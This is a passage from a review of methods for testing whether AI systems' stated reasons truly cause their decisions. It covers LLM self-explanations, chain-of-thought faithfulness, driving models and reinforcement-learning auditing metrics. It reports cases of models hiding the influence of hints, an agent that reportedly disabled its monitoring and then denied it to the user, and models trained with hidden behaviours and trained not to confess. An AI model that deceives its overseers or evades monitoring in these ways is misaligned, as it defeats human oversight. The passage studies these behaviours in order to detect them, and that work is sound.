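| Named fact v. irrelevant sentence, both at the rejected candidate | 25 v. 7 (3.57)† | 10 v. 6 (1.67) | 32 v. 15 (2.13) |
| Named fact v. irrelevant sentence, both at the unmentioned candidate | 17 v. 6 (2.83) | 13 v. 4 (3.25) | 22 v. 5 (4.40)† |
| Named fact at the rejected v. the unmentioned candidate | 34 v. 18 (1.89) | 15 v. 18 (0.83) | 51 v. 25 (2.04)† |
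| Irrelevant sentence at the rejected v. the unmentioned candidate | 19 v. 9 (2.11) | 11 v. 9 (1.22) | 36 v. 9 (4.00)† |

The odds ratio of 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26) is the best evidence that the stated reasons mattered, and the result held when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. But it comes from a net difference of 18 questions out of about 380, or under 5%. The same comparison was not significant in Part B or Part C, though Part B may have been too small to detect a real effect. Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to test for an effect at the unmentioned candidate. That test failed in Parts A and B, and its success in Part C depended on one model, Mistral-7B.

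The strongest result came from Part C, where the models were much more likely to switch to the rejected candidate when an irrelevant sentence was added to its profile than to the third candidate when the same sentence was added there. The rejected candidate may have been the runner-up. Before any edit, the models gave it about twice the probability of the third candidate, so a small disturbance could have put it ahead. Rastogi could neither confirm this explanation nor rule it out. Either way, if an auditor supplies the missing fact and the model switches, the auditor might take the stated reason to be genuine when the switch came only from disturbing the second choice.

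The relevant and irrelevant sentences also differed in how naturally they fitted the surrounding text. Among the third of questions where this difference was smallest, the 3.57 fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. In 17.1% of the responses that Rastogi could check, an early version of the software that read the models' choices wrongly recorded a candidate that the model had just rejected as the one it chose. With that error, the study would have reported six significant results instead of four.

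In about 32% of specific rejections, the reason was false because the profile already contained the fact that the model reported as missing. Such a reason might still be faithful if the model had misread the profile and rejected the candidate because of that error. In a pilot, the models named a defect in a rejected candidate for only 20.8% of questions when not asked to, compared with 72.5% when asked, and their accuracy was almost the same in both cases.

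The equivalent test for the delivery robot is to dry corridor A. A robot that avoids water would then take that corridor, but one that follows the strip would not. Results for rejected films and people are harder to interpret, because a candidate may have several defects and repairing one might not be enough to change the decision. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the models' stated reasons caused their original decisions.

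### Asking what would change the decision

Another approach is to have the model supply the counterfactual itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to judge whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Each model labelled a text, rewrote it as little as possible so that its own label would change, then labelled the new version. They measured faithfulness by how often the label changed.

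Larger models did much better. Across all the settings, the correlation between size and success was 0.87, and success rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The larger models' edits also fell more often on the words that human annotators had marked as evidence.

However, a successful edit doesn't require much self-knowledge. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" in a film review would alter almost any classifier's label, and any reader could suggest it. To show self-knowledge by the standard Nisbett and Wilson set for people, a model's edits would have to work better than an outsider's. An edit can also change several things at once. If a generated picture shows corridor A both dry and marked with the strip, the auditor can't tell which change mattered.

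Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key words behind their decision before editing. These edits were smaller and matched the human annotations better, but they changed the models' labels less often. Someone who judged explanations by how closely they resembled human reasons would have preferred the less faithful ones.

### Reasons written before the choice

Many current models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But studies from 2023 gave reason to doubt such reasoning. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, recall that Turpin and colleagues found models following biased cues without mentioning them. Lanham and colleagues found that models may reach the same answer even after someone cuts short or corrupts their reasoning.

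Newer models often do mention such cues, but not necessarily where a user would see it. *Lie to Me* (2026) planted hints in questions and looked for acknowledgements of them, both in the reasoning and in the answer that followed:

| Model | Acknowledged in the reasoning | Acknowledged in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
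| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

These figures are rough because they come from matching keywords. They still suggest that an auditor should read the reasoning and not rely on the answer's description of it. But a model that mentions a hint hasn't necessarily followed it. To find out whether it did, the auditor has to remove the hint and see whether the answer changes.

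A model may settle on an answer before it writes the reasoning that appears to lead to it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) showed that simple classifiers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it wrote the first word of reasoning. Altering that activity made the model change its answer. When the researchers steered the model towards a wrong answer, the reasoning sometimes relied on false premises to support it. At other times the premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them, and often the reasoning had both faults.

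### When asking for reasons changes the policy

Mendi and Bent studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent, so someone might well ask it why it didn't speak. It should speak at only about 13% of these points, for example to correct a mistake. The model, Qwen3-8B, can run with or without written reasoning, so they could compare the two modes with the same weights. They also trained a version on the decision alone.

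| Policy | Mode | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No reasoning | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original model | Reasoning | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Trained on the decision | No reasoning | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Trained on the decision | Reasoning | 62.4% | 23.7% |

Without reasoning, the original model spoke almost every time. With reasoning, it missed more than half of its opportunities to help. An auditor who turned on reasoning to find out why the assistant had interrupted would be questioning a policy that behaved very differently. The trained version without reasoning made the best decisions overall but left no reasoning to inspect, and turning reasoning on made its decisions much worse. Mendi and Bent call this a trade-off between capability and auditability. They found similar patterns in two larger models, though all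 the conversations were synthetic.

In the original model's reasoning mode, the reasoning did seem to contribute to the decision. Mendi and Bent trained simple classifiers to predict the decision from the network's internal activity. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the reasoning began, the score was 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 they got from the text of the conversation alone. By the end it was 0.976. For the version of the model trained on the decision, the score was already 0.997 before the model wrote anything. A high score at the end is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier may only be detecting what the model has written.

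Mendi and Bent therefore changed the reasoning and checked whether the decision changed. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed many decisions, but replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect came from disrupting the format, which pushed the model back towards speaking every time. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones than filler did, so the content had a modest effect. A test without the filler would have exaggerated that effect.

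They also tried to train the model to depend on its reasoning, with the reward

r = 1[decision correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep).

The first term is 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise. "Dep" is 1 if the decision after the full reasoning differs from the decision after a shortened version, and 0 otherwise. This bonus did not measurably improve faithfulness. Mendi and Bent think the model could have earned it by relying on the presence of some reasoning, whatever that reasoning said. After training, the model's stated reason for speaking matched the correct one 47.4% of the time, up from 37.8%. That makes the reasons better justifications, but doesn't show that the model spoke because of them.

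### Cars and robot arms that explain themselves

One way to judge a VLA's reasoning is to check whether it fits what the car or robot then does. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, did this for a driving model that describes the scene (z₁), justifies a move (z₂), names a manoeuvre (z₃) and then plans a path (a). With o as the camera's view, they check five pairs:

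F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

Each R is 1 if the two parts are consistent and 0 otherwise, so a single mismatch makes F zero. Foutter and colleagues call a policy faithful in the strict sense if each stage depends only on the one before, so that the camera's view can affect the path only through the written reasoning. They prove that such a policy always has F = 1 if the consistency checks are perfect. But an unfaithful policy can also have F = 1, because it can write a consistent account while computing the path some other way. The delivery robot could write "A is wet, so I will take B", take B, and still be following the strip.

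Evidence from Foutter and colleagues suggests that reasoning and driving can improve separately. On 200 scenes, they compared versions of Alpamayo, a leading family of driving models, before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned better paths even where its reasoning was unchanged or worse. The researchers then trained their own planner with a reward for consistency. On German roads that weren't in its training data, its reasoning passed all five checks 61.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a planner trained only to copy expert drivers' paths. Its average path error was about 4% higher than that planner's.

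A harder test used 66 scenes into which an image generator had inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists. The planner trained for consistency changed its path appropriately in 31.8% of scenes, but it both responded to the hazard and correctly gave it as the reason in only 7.6%. The researchers emphasise that this is 1.6 times the 4.6% scored by Alpamayo 1.5, but the difference is about five scenes against three. In one scene, the planner trained only on paths wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then planned to speed up.

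Changing the written reasoning gives more direct evidence about its effects. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a scene where Alpamayo 1.5 was about to turn left on a yellow arrow. It had written that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers replaced this with reasoning that mentioned the arrow, the car braked. They also tried this on DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. The model had written that the arm was gripping a packet of cream cheese when the arm was still reaching for it. Correcting this hardly changed the arm's movements.

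The same contrast appeared on a larger scale when Karnik and colleagues used a second model to detect faulty reasoning and steer it as the policy wrote. The share of Alpamayo's reasoning that an AI judge rated correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and collisions on difficult routes fell by 30.4%. For the robot arm, correct statements about what it was gripping rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its task success rate barely changed. An auditor reading the arm's improved reasoning would learn more about the scene, but little about why the arm moved as it did. Alpamayo's reasoning clearly does affect its driving, though Foutter and colleagues' results suggest that other influences can affect the driving without going through the reasoning.

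Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found an even larger effect when they gave a model incorrect reasoning but left its camera images unchanged. Its navigation score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. They then trained models to act first and explain afterwards, and these performed better in both driving and robotic manipulation. The training differed as well as the order, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. Still, it gives designers a reason to have models act first, so that the explanation can't affect the action. Such an explanation could still be accurate, but an auditor couldn't check it by editing it and seeing whether the action changed.

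Training a policy to plan from its own reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will rely on that reasoning. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes a driving model that learned first to reason and then to plan from its written reasoning. Its planning still became drastically worse when the researchers removed certain text from its input.

### When explanations help predict behaviour

There is also positive evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models from families such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

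gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. The models' actual gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was largest for questions about diabetes (42.8%) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

However, depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, and explained that when the numbers are equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

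The similar questions came from real records and differed from the original in at most two features. This keeps them realistic, but the test cannot separate features that always occur together in the records, as the strip and the dry corridor did in the robot's training.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a similar experiment with human participants as well as language models, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* counts those results as positive too. But Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that two faithfulness scores for the same kind of explanation can disagree substantially, so the choice of measure can matter a great deal.

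### Whether models know something about themselves that others don't

A model's explanation might be useful simply because it is sensible. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this by replacing each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. The paper concludes that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, although most of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation.

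Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used a stricter comparison. They built a system that looks for surprising behaviour by language models and investigates it by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B said a piece of code would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. The code had inputs named "max" and "min". The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigators renamed the inputs "a" and "b". So the names led it to say 9 rather than 11.

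Karvonen and colleagues then trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the results of such experiments. One version of each model learned to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and a separate version learned to predict how they would change the other model's. Models trained on another model's behaviour predicted it as well as that model predicted its own. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because a model's explanations may fit its own behaviour better than another model's do until the other model is trained on the same evidence.

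### Training models to report on themselves

Even without privileged access, training can make models better at answering questions about their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change what they had done. The models improved on new cases, including some from a different source, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did from reading the same conversation. These answers are close to what an auditor wants because each is a prediction that someone can check.

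Training models to give open-ended reasons was less successful. The explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because they included confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Methods that work well on planted hints can also help much less elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues cite one by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points with hints but by only 2 on more general questions.

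*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a more surprising result from training models on a fixed set of explanations of how the original model had behaved. As the models' behaviour changed, their explanations fit the new behaviour better than the training explanations did. This suggests that the models had learned to do more than repeat those explanations, but each worked on only one narrow task with a planted cue.

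Auditors can also ask a model about its habits instead of a single choice. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained small add-ons that make a model describe what it learned in its latest round of training. The method detected all seven hidden behaviours that researchers had implanted, such as giving harmful advice on one topic. For some of these, an earlier method consistently reported the wrong behaviour. The new method still made things up, but about half as often as the earlier one.

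A policy may also give a false report of the action itself. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an OpenAI agent removed a monitoring tool and then told the user that it hadn't. To make models more forthcoming, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained them to make factual errors and then admit them. Afterwards, the models were more likely to disclose hidden objectives when questioned, even when told to conceal them.

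This kind of training helps when a model has the relevant information and would otherwise withhold it. It wouldn't help the delivery robot if its language model couldn't detect that the strip controls the wheels. The robot could still answer, "Because A is wet," without trying to conceal anything.

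## Testing whether an answer names the cause

The answer "because A is wet" can come from reward bars, simulations, surrogates, altered states or the robot's own words. An auditor can test it the same way in each case, because it implies something about what the robot will do when the floor changes.

### From an answer to a prediction

The answer has to be specific enough that an experiment could prove it wrong. Atrey and colleagues reviewed claims based on importance maps and found some that no experiment could refute, such as the claim that a game-playing agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. They recommend that a claim state which objects the map highlights, what the agent has learned about them, and what the agent does as a result.

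The prediction drawn from a "why not?" answer should specify what changes, what stays fixed, and the foil. For example, "Because A is wet" implies that the robot will take A if the water moves to B and the strip stays where it is.

The auditor should write the prediction down before running the test. Otherwise, they can easily reinterpret the answer to fit whatever the robot did.

### Running the test

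The rest of the procedure is the same for any answer:

1. Change the factor that the answer names.
2. Make a matched change to something irrelevant.
3. Change the likeliest rival factor.
4. Do all this in states that played no part in forming the answer.
5. Count how often each change makes the policy choose the foil.

The irrelevant change shows how often the policy switches its decision just because something is different. Rastogi's extra sentences and Mendi and Bent's meaningless filler were irrelevant changes of this kind for language models. The irrelevant change should be as large and noticeable as the main change, and no more unfamiliar to the policy.

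Suppose the robot is less consistent than in earlier sections, and usually but not always follows the strip. The auditor suspects the strip and finds 120 new junctions where the robot takes B, which is dry and has the strip. Each B corridor also has a grey mark the same size as the strip, which appeared at random during training. The auditor divides the junctions at random into three groups of 40 and makes one change in each group. These are invented results:

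| Change | Robot switches to A | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip moves from B to A | 31 of 40 | 77.5% | 62% to 88% |
| Water moves from A to B | 2 of 40 | 5% | 1% to 17% |
| Grey mark moves from B to A | 3 of 40 | 7.5% | 3% to 20% |

The intervals allow for the luck of which junctions ended up in each group. They come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest textbook one when a rate is close to 0 or 100%:

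(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is 40, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The most useful figure is the difference of 70 percentage points between the strip and the grey mark (95% interval 51 to 81). The auditor can report that, at junctions like these, moving the strip usually makes the robot take A, and that the robot is not just reacting to any change on the floor. The answer "because of the strip" therefore passes. "Because A is wet" fails, since moving the water should have sent the robot into A if that were the cause.

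But the auditor can't rule out a small effect from water, because the difference between the water and the grey mark is −2.5 points, with an interval from −15 to +10. The robot also stayed in B at nine junctions after the strip moved, so it doesn't always follow the strip. If most of those junctions were near windows, the auditor might suspect that bright light matters, but would need new junctions to test that.

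The intervals also assume the 40 states are independent. The auditor would learn little more from forty consecutive camera frames of one approach to one junction than from a single frame. If an agent has memory, one trial can also affect the next. Atrey and colleagues say their method would not work well for repeated interventions on such agents, so the auditor should restart the robot before each trial.

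Another rival explanation is that the robot always turns left. The auditor can test this by mirroring the whole junction, so that B is on the right. A robot that follows the strip will then turn right into B, but one that always turns left will enter A. Atrey and colleagues call such a change "semantics-preserving" because it alters the picture but keeps the relationships that matter.

If no single change has much effect, the auditor should also try changing two factors together, in case either is enough on its own.

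### A result that supports no conclusion

Suppose a tool explains another robot's choice with "because B is brighter". Dimming B makes this robot switch at 12 of 40 junctions, and an irrelevant change makes it switch at 10 of 40. The difference is only 5 percentage points, with an interval from −14 to +24, so brightness might matter a good deal or not at all. Without the irrelevant change for comparison, 12 of 40 would look like an effect.

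The auditor should report this result as inconclusive, not as weak support for the answer. If the true rates were 30% and 25%, the auditor would need about 1,250 junctions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It might be better to find out first why an irrelevant change affects a quarter of this robot's choices.

Running many tests makes false positives more likely. An auditor who tests 20 irrelevant marks at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about one to look important by chance.

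### Scores based on masking and noise

Researchers who compare explanation tools usually compute a score over thousands of states instead of testing answers one by one. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, offer four such scores for tools that rank a policy's inputs by importance. Two of them mask inputs, which here means setting them to zero:

AIM(k) = share of actions that stay the same after masking the k most important inputs

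AUM(k) = share of actions that stay the same after masking the k least important inputs

A good ranking should have a low AIM and a high AUM. The other two scores add a little random noise to some of the inputs and measure how far the policy's output f moves:

PGI(k) = E[|f(x) − f(x′)|], with noise on the k most important inputs

PGU(k) = E[|f(x) − f(x′)|], with noise on the k least important inputs

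Here x is the actual state, x′ is a noisy copy, and E is the average over many copies. PGI should be high and PGU low. For each score, Xiong and colleagues combine the results for all values of k into one number.

These scores test the policy itself, but they can contradict each other. In Cart Pole, the pole-balancing game, TabularSHAP had the best AIM (0.134) and AUM (0.960) of seven tools. Yet noise on the inputs it ranked lowest moved the output more than noise on those it ranked highest (0.522 against 0.452). Xiong and colleagues attribute its mediocre noise scores to noise being an imprecise test.

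The zeros may be part of the problem. In Cart Pole, a zero means the cart is in the centre or the pole is upright, so masking an input with zero gives the policy false information instead of removing information. Suppose the delivery robot receives the strip's position as a number, with 0 for A and 1 for B. Masking that number would indicate that the strip is in A, and the robot would switch. If the designer had used 0 for B, masking would change nothing and the strip would look unimportant.

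Like blurring, masking can create states that the policy has never received as input. Olson and colleagues warn that a policy may give the foil a high probability in images that are obviously not from the game, or after changes too small for people to see. Noise is also a problem here because the strip is either in A or in B, so a small random shift in the number for its location describes no real building. PGI and PGU ignore the direction in which the policy's output changes, so they can't show whether it moved towards the foil.

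The colour of the mask can change the result of a masking test. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) started with a fully masked screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, starting with those ranked highest in each saliency map. With a good map, the uncovered pixels should quickly restore the agent's output for its original action. One method, which makes its maps by covering patches in black, scored 3.08 in Pac-Man when the test also used black masks, compared with 0.53 for random maps. With randomly coloured masks, it scored 0.54 and random maps scored 0.85. In one version of the test, random maps beat every method in two of the four games.

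Huber and colleagues also used the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), to separate what makes a state good from what makes one action better than the others. The advantage is closer to a contrastive question, because something that raises the value of every action equally can't explain the choice between them. Most methods regularly highlighted the game's score, which is a good sign of how well the agent is doing, but the method that did best on the advantage (with black masks) did not highlight it in any map the researchers looked at.

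A tool can also get a high score while revealing very little. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a mask marking every feature as important can earn the maximum reward without showing which features matter. To prevent this, it keeps the number of features marked as important small.

Xiong and colleagues' most convincing evidence comes from bots in the fighting game *Naraka: Bladepoint*. The bots were supposed to follow an attack with a skill called ShengLong, but they attacked twice first. When the developers asked why a bot hadn't used ShengLong, TabularSHAP attributed this to an input recording that the skill was unavailable. The cause was a bug that kept the game from registering that the bot was still on the ground after attacking. Once the developers fixed it, the bots learned the right sequence. That result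 supports the answer much better than a high AIM or AUM would, though the developers report no comparison with an irrelevant fix.

### Agreement with the policy

For surrogates, the usual measure is how often the surrogate e picks the same action as the policy π in n states:

agreement = (1/n) Σ 1[e(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)]

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) apply this measure to a tool that summarises an agent's behaviour as a graph. Each node is a group of similar states, with estimates of future reward and of the risk of breaking a safety rule. In a simulated navigation task, the graph matched 63.4% of the original agent's actions. The match rate fell to 42.8% when an attacker interfered with the agent, and to between 31.7% and 34.3% for three agents with added protection.

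Shefin and colleagues also compare the graph's risk estimates with those for the agent's policy. They write that the error stays below 33.5% even under attack, but their results range from 33.2% to 62.8%, and only one of the five agents is below 33.5%. For one protected agent, the graph was right 94.7% of the time about whether the task policy or the safety policy had chosen the action. They explain that the task policy made most of the decisions, so always guessing "task policy" would also have scored well.

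Low agreement with the policy is a good reason to distrust a surrogate, but high agreement does not show that the same factors determine the actions of both. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares a policy that uses the whole state with one that receives only part of it, and the two choose almost the same actions.

### Loss of reward

Cheng and colleagues describe a third common measure. Researchers remove whatever the explanation calls critical and see how much worse the agent does:

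fidelity = η(π) − η(π′)

Here η is the expected total reward, π is the original policy, and π′ is the same policy with the critical parts removed. Removing the same amount of non-critical material should make little difference. The parts can be moments instead of inputs, and researchers may then make the agent act at random at those moments.

This measures what affects the robot's reward, which may not be what affects its choice. If both corridors were worth 3, moving the strip could reverse every choice the robot makes without lowering its reward. If the robot chose at random at the junction in the original building, it would average 2.5 instead of 3. That would show that choosing well at the junction matters, but not what the robot looks at there.

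### Swapping the policy

An answer about a policy should depend on the policy. We can check this by running the same tool on a different policy. Huber and colleagues replaced the learned weights in their agents' networks with random ones, a layer at a time, starting with the output layer. Most of the importance maps changed substantially. The maps from one method, Noise Sensitivity, changed little when the output layer was random, although that layer has the most direct effect on the action. The method was measuring changes across all the actions. When the researchers made it measure only the chosen action, it became much more sensitive to the output layer.

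*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be routine. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of places searched. The paper lists several kinds of AI explanation that also look plausible for networks with random weights.

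The paper recommends comparing the result for the real network with results for randomised copies. With 20 copies, the probability that the real network outscores all of them by chance is at most 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Randomised copies are easy to beat, so the paper also suggests harder comparisons, such as partly trained checkpoints.

For the delivery robot, the best replacement is a robot that the auditor knows avoids water. If the tool gives the same answer for both robots, that answer can't identify which cue the delivery robot uses. Different answers are encouraging but don't prove that either is right.

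### Planting a cause

Researchers can also train a policy whose reasons they already know. For example, they might train one robot with a strip that always marks the dry corridor and another with a strip placed at random. After confirming by intervention that only the first robot follows the strip, they would ask the same tool to explain both robots' choices. A good tool should name the strip for the first robot but not for the second, which is included to catch tools that always name the strip.

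Cues are easy to plant in control tasks. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) plants them in versions of Cart Pole and Reacher, though it aims to stop agents relying on the cue, not to test explanations. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tests explanations by having people use them to identify an agent's goal.

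In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) planted preferences in the language models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented a shopper for each of 100 kinds of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each shopper had a random weight, from −100 to +100, for each of five features, such as ceiling height, and chose the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each shopper without showing them the weights.

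The researchers then used new choices to estimate the weights the models were using, and these estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 and 0.87. When asked in separate conversations, the models reported weights that correlated with the estimates at 0.54 and 0.50. For the original models, without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. Because the planted weights were random, the models couldn't use common sense to guess them, so the test meets the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set for people. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the shoppers, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

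Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Qwen3-32B, and compared two checkpoints:

| Correlation | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Choices with planted weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reports with weights in use | 0.25 | 0.83 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the model had largely learned to choose as the shoppers would but could not describe how it chose. So good performance on a task is no evidence that a policy can report its reasons. Two smaller models chose well but gave reports that correlated negatively with their choices.

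An accurate report could still come from a different process than the choice did. Atkinson and colleagues therefore measured which parts of the network contributed to the choices and which to the reports in 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same new shopper, but one started from the earlier checkpoint and the other from the later one. On a scale where 1 means the choices and reports drew on the network in an identical pattern, the average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. This suggests that the accurate reports used some of the same parts of the network as the choices. However, every accurate model started from the later checkpoint, so part of the difference may come from the extra training.

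### Questioning models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the test harder by training models not to confess. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

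The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. It did best on behaviours visible in normal replies, such as flattery, so some of its successes came from watching the target model rather than from the target's explanations. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many different openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format.

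The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A tool that works on one kind of planted cause may therefore fail on another, and natural causes may differ from both. Sheshadri and colleagues say that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely.

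One tool altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, but it lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to misbehaviour that nobody had planted, and the investigator wasted time on these confessions. An auditor who treats a confession as proof could be misled in the same way, so it helps to ask the same questions of a model without the suspected misbehaviour.

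These audits look for habits, not the reason behind a single choice. To show that a model's preference for Russia led it to recommend a particular policy, an auditor would still have to change the country in the question and see whether the recommendation changed.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The answer stays the same after the auditor swaps in a policy known to work differently | The tool is describing the task or the scene, not the policy |
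| A bystander who has never seen the policy gives the same answer | The answer may come from common sense |
| The tool can explain good choices but not bad ones | It produces justifications |
| No possible behaviour would count against the answer | The answer is too vague to test |
| The tool marks nearly every input as important | It is avoiding mistakes by not choosing between causes |
| An irrelevant change alters as many choices as the named factor does | The policy is reacting to the disturbance |
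| The policy abandons the fact but doesn't choose the foil | The answer explains a different contrast, or the altered state is too strange |
| The score depends on the colour or value of the mask | The test is measuring the effect of the mask |
| A surrogate matches the recorded trips but fails on staged ones | It has learned a cue that usually accompanies the real one |
| The effect disappears in new states | The auditor fitted the answer to the original states, or it was chance |
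| A model also confesses to behaviour that nobody planted | The questioning or the tool is producing the confession |

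## What the answers let people find out

A faithful answer helps an auditor only if the auditor learns something from it. Researchers who test explanations on people usually measure whether people like them, can use them to predict the agent's next action, or can use them to work out what the agent is aiming at or relying on. An auditor needs to do the last of these, and people who like an explanation or can predict the next action from it may not be able to. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers et al., 2025) cites a survey that found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning.

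### Recognising an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats dots and avoids ghosts. One agent earned rewards for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it survived, so it learned to die quickly. The researchers showed 100 people moments from the game, each with an explanation of one agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals that agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

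| What people saw | Correct answers | Ease of identifying the goal (1 to 5) | Understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| An importance map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

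The last two columns show people's own ratings, which poorly predict the results in the first column. People felt they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, but they did little better than guessing with it. The list of expected rewards got the lowest ratings but the second-best results. Confidence was also misleading. When people were "very confident" in an answer based on the next action, they were right 20.8% of the time.

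Even 34.9% overstates how well people could identify the agents. People identified the agent whose goal was to die 50.5% of the time, but it was the only one with negative rewards, so they could recognise it by the minus sign. The average for the other three agents was about 30%. The importance maps misled people, since the most popular answer with them was wrong for all four agents.

Participants couldn't ask questions or choose a foil, and none of the explanations compared the agent's action with an alternative, so the study didn't test "why not?" dialogues. Towers and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants found the instructions confusing and that four questions per method is not many. But with contrastive answers, too, people misjudge how well they understand and have difficulty inferring a goal from an explanation of one move.

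An auditor's task is also harder than the participants' was, because the participants were given a list of four goals that included the right one, and an auditor has no such list. The study counted the reward used in training as the correct answer, but an agent can learn a different goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, was trained to collect a coin but learned to run to the right.

### What people like

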